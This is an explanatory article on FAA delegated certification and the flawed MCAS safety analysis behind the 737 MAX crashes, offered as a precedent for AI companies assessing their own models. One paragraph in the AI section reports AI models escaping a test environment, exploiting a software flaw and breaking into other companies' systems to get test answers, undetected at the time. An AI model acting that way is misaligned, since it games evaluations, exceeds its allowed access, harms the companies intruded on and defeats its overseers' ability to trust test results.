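# Delegated aircraft certification after the 737 MAX as a precedent for AI developers assessing their own systems

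## What is delegated certification, and why is it compared with AI companies testing their own models?

Delegated certification is an arrangement in which a safety regulator authorises private people or companies to do part of its checking. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, relies on it heavily, with a manufacturer's own employees making many of the official findings that its design meets the safety rules. The arrangement drew fierce criticism after two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite the case as a warning, because the companies that build the most capable AI models also do most of the work of judging whether those models are dangerous.

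### What the FAA approves, and who does the approving

An aviation regulator sets safety requirements, certifies aircraft that meet them, and can later withdraw its approval. US rules split certification into three approvals, which the FAA's *Certification* page lists. A type certificate approves a design, including its component parts. A production certificate means the FAA accepts that a company's people, facilities and quality system can produce copies that match the design. An airworthiness certificate means that a particular finished aircraft matches the approved design and is in a condition to fly safely.

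A type certificate alone does not authorise anyone to fly an aircraft, according to the textbook *Airworthiness*. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, only FAA inspectors and the agency's authorised designees may issue one, and the FAA can revoke it if the aircraft stops matching its design or is no longer fit to fly.

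A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, records that the FAA granted the amended certificate on 8 March 2017 and that the MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the agency first certified in 1967.

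The FAA can delegate certification work at the design stage or at the end of the production line. Large manufacturers mainly receive this authority through Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), an FAA programme under which a unit inside the company performs certification functions for the agency. At Boeing, the unit's authorized representatives are company employees, but they act for the government when they judge that a system complies with a safety rule (a "finding of compliance"). The FAA decides which certification work to delegate to the unit and which to retain for its own engineers. Even on retained work, the FAA's engineers mostly read tests and analysis that the manufacturer produced, because the applicant must show that its design complies.

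The FAA rejects the description "Boeing certified its own plane", which people often use as shorthand for this arrangement. In a statement quoted by the trade magazine Aerospace Testing International, the agency said it has "never allowed companies to police themselves or self-certify their aircraft". This is formally correct, because the FAA issued the type certificate and an authorized representative acts in its name. But people who talk about self-certification are usually asking who did the analysis and who reviewed it, and for much of the MAX, Boeing staff did both. "Delegated certification" is the more accurate term, though it doesn't specify how much independent checking took place.

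### The two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs, and in each a faulty sensor gave the flight computer a false reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. That reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, until the crews could no longer recover. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. The aircraft was still grounded 18 months later, when the House committee's staff finished their report.

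MCAS was part of the approved design, so every MAX carried it, and an inspector comparing a finished aircraft with its drawings would have found the software as specified. The mistake was judging the design safe, which is why the difference between the two kinds of certificate matters.

After the crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. The FAA (2026) announced in July 2026 that it would hand that job back. The agency and the company had been issuing certificates on alternate weeks, and the FAA had seen comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. That is decent evidence about how well Boeing now builds aircraft, but it has little bearing on whether Boeing's employees should make findings about a new design.

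The committee's Democratic majority staff blamed Boeing for its design and management and the FAA for its oversight. They noted that Boeing and the FAA had each suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The staff took this as proof that the system needed repair, since a compliant model had crashed twice in under five months. Even if that conclusion is too quick, the apparent compliance makes the MAX different from a case in which a company simply ignored the rules.

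### AI developers as judges of their own models

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of these companies, counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best available. It counts a company as a developer if it trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. The dangers include models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and models that do harmful things nobody asked them to do.

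AI companies mostly assess the dangers of their models themselves. A developer writes a policy on which capabilities to test for and what safeguards each one requires, runs the tests, and decides whether to release the model. No regulator in the United States issues anything like a type certificate for an AI model. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier models, relies mainly on disclosure, and the legislature wrote in it that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

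Outsiders also take part in assessing AI models. OpenAI describes three kinds of work it has commissioned since it launched GPT-4: independent tests of risky capabilities, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems before release that developers then fixed. In autumn 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the field's independence. By then, key companies had committed to giving evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

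Outsiders also test AI companies' models, but they have no right to access them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. FAA engineers may also have too little time or information, but Boeing cannot sell a new airliner without the agency's certificate, whereas an AI company can generally stop inviting an evaluator it dislikes.

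In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had escaped a sealed test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had got into the systems of three other companies some months before. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment access to the internet, and nobody noticed the intrusions when they happened.

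Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That seems right for Anthropic's case but is a little too strong for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's security team had independently noticed suspicious activity.

### The comparison as an argument

Freedman and Hadfield write that if Boeing found a structural problem in testing, it would not be the only one judging whether the aircraft was ready to fly. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) use Boeing to make nearly the opposite point in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They write that trust between Boeing and the FAA had replaced independent verification in the oversight of the MAX, and they find the same dynamic in AI companies that write, run and enforce their own safety policies.

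Both uses are fair. Aviation had an outside judge with legal power, which AI mostly lacks, and in this case the outside judge depended on what the manufacturer told it. Put together, the comparison comes to something like this:

1. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in reliance on safety analysis that Boeing had done, and Boeing employees made many of the findings on the FAA's behalf.
2. Boeing had commercial reasons to rate the risks low.
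3. The analysis of MCAS was wrong, the FAA did not correct it in time, and 346 people died.
4. Frontier AI developers also analyse the dangers of their own products, also have commercial reasons to rate them low, and face weaker outside checks than Boeing did.
5. **So** governments and the public should not rely on developers' self-assessment alone.

The word "alone" keeps the conclusion modest. Nobody in this debate proposes that developers stop testing their own models, and Brundage and colleagues present audits as an addition to internal safety work. Even a defender of the FAA could accept the conclusion, since the FAA never formally relied on Boeing alone. Using the MAX to argue for a particular remedy, such as licensed private auditors or government approval of each model, requires further premises about why the FAA's checking failed and whether the new checker would do better. Brundage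 and colleagues draw two lessons of this kind. They argue that auditors must be genuinely independent of the companies they assess, and that even an independent overseer risks becoming a rubber stamp if it lacks its own technical expertise. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models, and so have a professional stake in more auditing.

Boeing's incentives were more mixed than the argument suggests. The House committee's staff documented heavy pressure to keep up with Airbus's competing A320neo, which led to efforts to cut costs and protect the schedule. But crashes are also terrible for business. Aerospace Testing International put the likely cost of the MAX crisis to Boeing at more than 18 billion dollars, almost a fifth of the company's annual sales. Brundage and colleagues, who do not defend self-assessment, say that the interests of the aviation industry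 and the public have generally been well aligned, and that this has helped produce an exceptional safety record. A manufacturer, like an AI developer, seems to have strong reasons to avoid disaster and also strong reasons, on any given day, to believe that a particular shortcut will not cause one.

Most of the disagreement, however, turns on two questions that the numbered premises pass over.

One question is whether delegation caused the failure or was merely in place when it happened. The House committee's findings contain evidence on both sides. In 2016 a Boeing authorized representative raised concerns inside the company about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effect of faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The representative did not pass these concerns on to the FAA. This is strong evidence of a link to delegation, because the representative's job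 was to represent the FAA. But the committee staff also found that Boeing withheld information from the FAA, which a company can do under any system that depends on its data, and that FAA managers had sided with Boeing over their own technical experts on other design questions, which is a failure inside the regulator.

The evidence also has a selection problem. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly after disasters, and they say that such cases show how organisations drift into failure but not how often. Flying became safer over decades in which delegation was in use, so two crashes of one aircraft model cannot settle whether delegation does more harm than good.

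Unlike an aircraft manufacturer with delegated authority, a frontier AI developer that tests its own model is not standing in for a regulator, so strictly speaking nobody has delegated anything to it. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge another difference, which is that engineers can inspect a physical part and measure its wear, while the failures of AI models are more diffuse and it is often unclear whether odd behaviour is a warning sign. They think this should increase the concern, since people cannot correct what they cannot see. They may be right about the danger, but it is less clear that outside checks are the remedy, because an outside checker would have the same difficulty telling a safe model from an unsafe one and would usually know the model less well than its developers.

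## How does the FAA hand certification work to manufacturers?

US law has let manufacturers' employees contribute to the government's safety checks for about as long as it has regulated aircraft. The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) let the Secretary of Commerce, who then rated aircraft for airworthiness, rely on reports from qualified employees of the manufacturer.

### From designated engineers to company units

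The FAA calls any private person or organisation that acts on its behalf a "designee". Its predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, set up programmes to appoint individual designees in the 1940s, according to the rule that created ODA (FAA, 2005). One of these programmes produced the Designated Engineering Representative, an engineer who approved technical data for the government while working for a manufacturer or as a consultant. After the MAX crashes, the US transport secretary asked a panel of aviation experts to review the certification process. According to its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), Designated Engineering Representatives employed by Boeing took part in certifying the company's own 707 airliner in the 1950s, half a century before ODA existed.

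In the 1950s the industry was growing faster than the agency, which began to delegate work to whole companies as well as individuals. The first scheme covered small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the FAA added separate schemes for businesses that alter, repair or inspect aircraft.

The FAA's Administrator may delegate to a qualified private person the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, as well as the issuing of the certificate. The FAA takes "person" to include organisations, as it restated in 2026 in the notice *N 8100.20*. Congress granted this power in its modern form in section 314 of the Federal Aviation Act, *Public Law 85-726* (1958), and did not change its substance until 2020. The power is now in section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, under the heading *Issuance of certificates*.

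The Administrator can withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, and can reconsider anything a designee has done. If the Administrator finds a designee's action unreasonable or unwarranted, he or she must change or reverse it. But section 44702(d) does not prohibit delegating to someone who works for the applicant.

In 2005 the FAA replaced its various schemes for delegating work to companies with one, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The change widened the range of work a company could do and dropped the requirement that it already hold an FAA certificate. The rule calls the company the "ODA holder" and requires the unit that does the delegated work to have at least two members. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a holder must have enough facilities, staff and relevant experience. The FAA may then delegate to it any function that the statute allows and the agency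 considers appropriate.

In 2005 the FAA denied that this was self-certification, arguing that a designee who performs a delegated function is legally distinct from the employer and acts independently of it. To protect that independence in practice, the regulation on the *Responsibilities of an ODA Holder* requires the company, which is the party most likely to interfere, to give the unit's members enough authority and to keep conflicting duties or other interference from affecting their work.

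Of the 36 people and organisations that commented on the proposal, eleven expressed general support, including Gulfstream and manufacturers' trade associations, and fourteen opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions with members at the FAA. Several opponents pointed to earlier problems with designees, and more than one wanted the agency to spend its money on inspectors instead. The FAA considered delegated organisations' approvals as good as its own, though it was judging a programme it ran. Boeing moved to ODA in 2009 and used it for the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X.

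### One project, from application to certificate

The 737 MAX is an example of how a large project runs. Boeing applied in January 2012 and explained the design to the FAA in meetings that spring. The two then worked out the certification basis, the list of regulations the aircraft has to meet. The applicant proposes the list and the FAA makes the final decision. Because Boeing was seeking an amended type certificate, areas unchanged since the 737-800 could stay under the older rules, and the FAA did not have to examine them again. Changed areas had to meet the rules in force when Boeing applied, with some exceptions. The FAA established the basis in February 2014 and was still evaluating details in 2015.

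The Special Committee asked nearly everyone it interviewed whether a new type certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. The experts consistently said no. Many of them worked for the FAA or the industry, which had reasons to prefer that answer, but it has some logic, since MCAS was a change and the FAA had to look at changes with or without a new certificate. The committee still wanted the FAA to pay more attention to how a changed item interacts with the rest of an old design.

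The company next prepares certification plans, each describing how it will show that part of the design meets the rules that apply to it, through analysis, laboratory tests and flight tests. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2016), the order in force when the MAX received its certificate, required a company with an ODA to send its plan with a "program notification letter" recommending where the FAA should get involved. An FAA oversight team, formally the Organization Management Team, reviewed the letter and replied in writing. The company's representatives generally could not start work on the project until the team had agreed.

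The team replied that the FAA could retain an area where the company had performed badly, where its earlier approvals had led to problems in service, or where it had not yet shown that it could judge compliance. The FAA could also retain areas critical to safety, especially subjective ones. It could also delegate everything the rules allowed.

The procedures favored delegation. The instruction required FAA staff to give a reason for each area they wanted to take part in, but not for leaving an area to the company. The 2016 version also required staff, "when possible", to let companies handle regulations that an FAA risk tool rated as high-risk.

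For the MAX, the FAA and Boeing agreed on 93 detailed certification plans, and the FAA initially retained 58 of them. It also kept 67 of the 129 plans for certification flight tests. Keeping more than half of the plans at the start does not suggest lax oversight, but the FAA delegated more of them as the project went on and it "grew more comfortable" with the design and the testing, according to the committee. The counts also don't show how much risk each plan carried.

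At a company with an ODA, project engineers produce the analysis and test results to show that a design complies. Another employee, an authorized representative, reviews them and, if they are good enough, makes the finding by signing a statement of compliance on an FAA form. On a retained item, the representative signs the same form only to recommend approval, and the FAA then makes the finding.

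From October 2016, oversight teams could let a company skip the representative's approval on low-risk matters and rely on the company's own showing of compliance. The company must already have won FAA approval for the same kind of data with the same method, and it had to use either the same people or a documented process that the FAA could audit.

The company's ODA administrator, who runs the unit, normally chaired the formal board meetings that marked the stages of a project, although the FAA's team leader could choose to chair them instead. Boeing began its test flights in January 2016, and the FAA finished its own in February 2017. Like any applicant, Boeing had to sign a statement certifying that it had met the requirements. The FAA issued the certificate in March 2017.

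The FAA also audits the unit itself. When the committee reported, the oversight team carried out a detailed audit every two years, and each member reviewed their own specialty every year. Most of the team overseeing Boeing came from an FAA office in the Seattle area dedicated to that work. In October 2025 the agency issued a new version of its *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), which ended the fixed two-year audit. According to its *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), inspectors now plan continuing checks over one to four years, depending on the company's record and the complexity of its authority.

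Most of the eight headings for these checks, such as training, records and internal audits, concern how the unit runs. Such checks can establish that a representative had the right training and followed the manual, but they are less likely to reveal a competent representative's mistaken engineering judgement unless the inspector happens to review that approval.

### What the FAA must keep for itself

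Designees may not approve new or unproven technologies, or departures from FAA policy. They also may not approve exemptions, special conditions or equivalent-safety findings, all of which change what the rules require of a particular design. An exemption releases an applicant from a rule. A special condition is an extra rule that the FAA writes for one design because the existing rules don't adequately cover a novel or unusual feature. An equivalent-safety finding accepts a design that doesn't literally comply with a rule but is just as safe. The 2016 procedures also reserved the interpretation of airworthiness standards for the FAA. The committee describes decisions of this kind as inherently governmental.

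A company may not rewrite the certification rules, but it may judge whether its design meets rules the FAA has rewritten. For example, once the FAA has defined the terms of an equivalent-safety finding, the company's engineering and flight-test representatives can determine whether the aircraft meets those terms.

The limit also works only if someone at the FAA recognises that a feature is new. An engineer who thinks a function is a routine revision has no reason to write a special condition for it or to retain the item. The FAA decides for itself what is significant or novel, but it does so early in the project and mostly from information the applicant provides. When the committee reported, regulations did not require applicants to tell the FAA about their design assumptions. In practice, applicants conveyed the critical ones while discussing how they would show compliance, so the system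 depended on them knowing which assumptions were critical.

Boeing's application for the MAX identified twelve significant changes, including new engines, reshaped wingtips and a longer nose landing gear. MCAS was grouped with the other flight control changes under the eleventh item, "system revisions", rather than listed separately. The committee says the FAA did review MCAS, as part of the flight control system.

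The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, was harsher. It concluded that the FAA knew too little about the function to assess Boeing's proposals for certifying it (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA Boeing Max Certification Report*, 2019). It also found that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). Both accounts can be true, because an engineer can conscientiously review a function from an incomplete description of it.

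The FAA could delegate certification work on a feature even when it recognised the feature as new. Under the 2016 procedures, novelty was a reason for the FAA to step in if the company lacked sufficient experience with the feature, so an established manufacturer could often argue that it had the experience. In 2020 Congress added a limit on delegation that depends on how severe a failure could be, whether or not the feature is new.

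### How ODA changed the line to the FAA

Under the older arrangement, the FAA supervised its designees individually. Each Designated Engineering Representative had a managing office at the agency and an adviser there, who observed the engineer's work during normal dealings, read the paperwork and gave a rating. An engineer with doubts about an employer's design therefore had a regular contact at the regulator. *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions, says a representative might have worked with the same FAA engineers for years and come to trust them.

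Under an ODA, the FAA supervises the company's unit and the company supervises the people in it. The FAA's *General ODA Outreach*, a briefing on designees who test pilots and mechanics, compares this with the FAA's supervision of individual designees. An FAA specialist appoints, manages, oversees and trains an individual designee and keeps the records. Under an ODA, the company selects the unit's members and does the rest of this work itself, while an FAA team appoints and oversees the company. Boeing chose its representatives in roughly this way, within FAA guidelines.

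Official correspondence changed in the same way. Under the 2016 procedures, the ODA administrator, a company employee, sent the project's plans to the FAA, and the head of the FAA team replied to the administrator. A representative's concerns could easily go no further than the unit's managers, and the 2016 concerns about MCAS stayed inside Boeing.

The organisation chart does not fully explain that silence, since a designated engineer under the older system could also draw a salary from the manufacturer and could also have kept quiet. But an adviser who spoke to that engineer regularly might have asked the right question, or noticed that something was bothering him or her. A team that supervises a unit through its administrator has fewer chances to do so, even if its members are diligent.

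The FAA has since restored part of the older arrangement. Its *Crosswalk*, a guide to how earlier policies fit into the 2025 procedures, lists two memos from October 2021. Under one, the FAA approves the unit members whom aircraft and engine makers select. Under the other, it assigns advisers to engineering and flight-test members at Boeing, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney.

### Why the FAA delegates at all

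The simplest argument for delegation is that designees far outnumber the FAA's own certification staff. The committee counted about 7,500 designees in January 2020, while the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, which approves designs and oversees production, had a total staff of about 1,340. Boeing's unit alone had 1,399 members, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing, which was more than the service employed. These counts somewhat overstate the labor designees contribute, because they represent the FAA only while performing a delegated task and may spend much of their time on other work.

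The workload is also large. Between 2013 and 2017 the service issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing designs, and 10,340 approvals for replacement and modification parts. It also issued 1,809 airworthiness directives, which order owners to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft in service. When the FAA created ODA, it cited a 1993 finding by Congress's audit office that certification work had grown fivefold in 50 years.

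Defenders of delegation also argue that designees have more current expertise. The committee reported that specialists at the FAA and in industry believed a system staffed entirely by the government would fall behind. Engineers who join the FAA often have industry experience but can lose touch with the newest technology, while designees work with it every day. The FAA acknowledged that it had neither the resources nor the ability to keep pace with rapid technical change. In its public explanation of the designee programme, the FAA also says that delegating routine tasks lets it concentrate on critical and novel ones.

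Congress could fix a staff shortage by paying for more inspectors, as some opponents of the 2005 rule wanted, but that would help much less if the relevant knowledge exists mainly at the manufacturer. In that case, the FAA will also struggle to pick out the novel items it should review itself and to notice a representative's mistakes. A lack of expertise at the FAA is a good reason to use industry's engineers, but it also casts doubt on whether the FAA can supervise them, unless the agency keeps enough specialists of its own to follow their reasoning.

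Congress nevertheless pressed for more delegation. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 required the agency to make progress toward "achieving full utilization" of delegation. The act became law on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. It also required the FAA to set up a central *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office* to make its oversight of companies more consistent. The FAA set up the office in 2019.

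The committee, which was asked to improve the process, not to find fault, gave weight to the safety record. Deaths on US air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. This is weak evidence that delegation helps. The committee credited better technology, training, procedures and oversight together, and the 2019 figure excludes both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign.

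The FAA has continued to delegate work to organisations since the crashes. Under the 2025 procedures, qualified organisations can obtain an ODA to conduct the tests that lead to pilot and mechanic certificates, and the agency expects them to use far fewer individual designees for the same work. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a trade association's summary, quotes the FAA's reason that managing organisations is more efficient than managing many individuals.

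## How did a flawed safety analysis of MCAS get through?

MCAS began as a small correction to how the 737 MAX felt in a manoeuvre that airline pilots almost never fly. A year before certification, Boeing greatly expanded its role but kept relying on the safety analysis it had done for the original one. That analysis already contained a doubtful calculation and an untested assumption about pilots, so updating it for the new role might not have prevented the crashes.

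### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

To compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing fitted the 737 with larger engines. The 737, a 1967 design, sits close to the ground, and the engines on the previous model, the 737 NG (Next Generation), had only 17 inches of ground clearance. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further forward and higher, where they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. If this angle, between the wing and the oncoming air, grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

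The problem appeared in the wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre that takes the aircraft to a high angle of attack at high speed. According to staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, pilots pulling back on the control column felt the resistance slacken, but the FAA requires a smooth transition. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then chose software.

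Pilots normally set, or "trim," the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without a constant push or pull on the control column. They pitch the nose up or down with the elevator, a hinged surface at the stabilizer's rear edge. MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how heavy the column felt. The regulations had never accounted for that use, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, submitted to the FAA.

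Boeing had used an earlier MCAS on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. That version took readings from at least two angle-of-attack sensors and could move the stabilizer only once per activation. Pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column. The MAX also had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, but its MCAS read only one per flight, alternating between them.

The first version of MCAS on the 737 MAX activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor alone would rarely have triggered it, because airline flights seldom reach high g-forces.

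Then Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved extending MCAS to low speeds and to ordinary, 1g flight. A stabilizer has less effect at low speed and has to move further, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, more than four times the original. With the g-force condition gone, one false reading could trigger MCAS in a normal climb.

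The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, took part in the inquiries into both crashes. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. They could stop or reverse it with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

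### How a severity grade sets the design

Boeing had to show the FAA that dangerous failures of MCAS would be rare enough. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways a function can fail and grades each failure by severity. The grade determines how rare the failure must be. In a later document, the system safety assessment, they show that the design meets that target. If the grade is too low, the design can be too weak even when every later calculation is correct.

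The industry's usual ceilings are as follows.

| Grade | Effect of the failure | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or a heavier workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

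Boeing graded a failure of MCAS to activate when needed as minor. It graded unwanted activation as major in normal flight and as hazardous in a wind-up turn.

For the hazardous case, Boeing took credit for how seldom an airliner flies that way. FAA guidance on flight testing gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 that an aircraft will be in the "operational flight envelope", a region beyond normal flight that includes wind-up turns. Harm would need both the failure and the flight condition, so Boeing multiplied the two probabilities:

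(chance of MCAS failing) × (1 in 1,000) = 1 in 10 million

The function itself then needed a failure rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, rather than the 1 in 10 million required without the credit.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard way to show compliance with the system safety rule. In the panel's view, the 1 in 1,000 figure is for choosing which conditions to test for handling, not for calculating failure rates. Multiplying by it is sound if the failure is dangerous only in the rare condition, which was a reasonably accurate description of the early MCAS. After the redesign, an unwanted activation could also endanger an aircraft climbing normally after take-off, as nearly every flight does, and multiplying by 1 in 1,000 makes no sense in that case.

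Boeing graded an MCAS failure in normal flight separately, but only as "major". At the usual ceiling, that grade would have required a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100,000. This is stricter than the 1 in 10,000 from the wind-up turn, so it would have been the effective limit. A "hazardous" grade in normal flight would have required a rate 100 times lower.

In a fleet of 300 airliners that each fly ten hours a day, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 per flight hour would occur about every three days. At 1 in 100,000 it would occur about once a month, at 1 in 10 million about once in nine years, and at 1 in a billion about once in 900 years. These rates are upper limits, and a real system may fail much less often. But if a failure could occur somewhere in the fleet once a month, crews need to be able to handle it every time.

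A catastrophic grade would have changed the requirement to 1 in a million with the credit, or 1 in a billion without it. It would also have brought in a rule that applies however unlikely the failure is. Under FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, which the House committee's staff quote, the failure of one component should never cause a catastrophe, and the agency's fail-safe principle for airliners has the same effect. Boeing therefore could not have kept an MCAS that relied on a single sensor.

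The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which jetways, ground equipment or birds damaged angle-of-attack sensors on US aircraft. In December 2015 one of Boeing's authorized representatives asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Under a "major" grade, MCAS could have that vulnerability and still meet every requirement.

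### Four seconds

Boeing could justify the milder grades because it expected pilots to stop an unwanted activation quickly. It treated the event as a runaway stabilizer, a failure in which the trim motor moves the stabilizer on its own. Pilots learn to respond by holding the column firmly, disconnecting the autopilot, flipping two cutout switches that disable the electric trim, and adjusting the stabilizer by hand with a wheel.

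The expected response time came from FAA guidance for flight tests. Test pilots know which failure is coming, so the FAA tells them to wait before responding, often for one second to represent recognition and three more to represent reaction. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to use the resulting four seconds as a design assumption about ordinary crews. The panel found no studies supporting this assumption. The three-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews constantly monitored the autopilot. A NASA study of working airline pilots found much slower responses, even to events they expected. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

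MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome. But in a related compliance test, which checks that an aircraft handles acceptably when it is out of trim, Boeing used 0.2 degrees a second, the speed of the ordinary electric trim with the flaps up. It tested the aircraft 0.6 degrees out of trim, which is how far the stabilizer moves in three seconds at that rate.

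| Time before the pilot reacts | Ordinary electric trim (0.2° a second) | MCAS (0.27° a second) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.6° | 0.81° |
| 4 seconds | 0.8° | 1.08° |
| 10 seconds | 2.0° | 2.5° (2.7° without the limit) |

MCAS would reach its 2.5-degree limit after about 9.3 seconds. That fits the flight recorder data, in which the first activation lasted 10 seconds on the Lion Air flight and 9 seconds on the Ethiopian one. The 2.5-degree limit is just over four times what the compliance test covered.

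The earlier version of MCAS would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees in a little over two seconds. A pilot who reacted in four seconds and one who reacted in ten would therefore have faced the same stabilizer position, which Boeing had tested. Under the new limit, the slower pilot would be more than twice as far out of trim as the quicker one. The redesign made Boeing's assumption about reaction time matter much more, at least for a single activation.

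Boeing had known since the start of the programme that a pilot might respond slowly to a runaway stabilizer. In November 2012 one of its engineers wrote to colleagues about simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One test pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic", because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The engineer asked whether trained pilots would respond quickly enough to justify rating the failure hazardous, or whether Boeing should assume that some would not and rate it catastrophic. Boeing kept the hazardous rating, and its internal documents repeated the ten-second result for years, apparently without anyone telling the FAA.

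That session did not reproduce the accidents. The simulated stabilizer kept moving until the pilot reacted, during a hard turn at high speed, whereas in the two accidents MCAS moved the stabilizer in separate bursts as the airliners climbed after takeoff. The early MCAS could not have moved the stabilizer for that long in one activation, because each activation was limited to 0.6 degrees. But ten seconds of movement at MCAS's speed would be 2.7 degrees, and from March 2016 a single activation could move the stabilizer nearly that far. Boeing had brought MCAS much closer to a case that its own pilot had judged catastrophic, and this would have been a good time to reopen the engineer's question.

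Boeing kept the hazardous grade on the grounds that pilots would be trained to recognise the runaway and would work as a team. On 30 March 2016, hours after its leaders approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, according to the House committee's staff. Pilots still learned the general procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but most did not know that MCAS existed or that it could start again after they had corrected it.

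### The missing alarms

Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the fault that might cause it to move. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose going down. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree.

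The NTSB compared three flights on which this happened, the two that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had a different crew. The earlier crew corrected several activations, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and used the cutout switches. They turned the electric trim back on, saw the problem return, switched the trim off again and landed safely. The next day's crew countered more than 20 activations with the trim switches in about six minutes, but did not fully correct the last few. The Ethiopian crew appears to have used the cutout switches while the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Recorder data suggest that they later restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

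The pilots did much of what Boeing expected. The Lion Air crew trimmed against MCAS repeatedly, and the Ethiopian crew found the right switches. But none of the three crews ran the whole procedure as soon as MCAS first moved, and Boeing's grades depended on a prompt response. Using the switches late is also hard, because pilots must then turn the trim wheel by hand, and the force needed rises with speed and with the distance out of trim. The Boeing engineering simulator that the Joint Authorities Technical Review tried did not reproduce this force.

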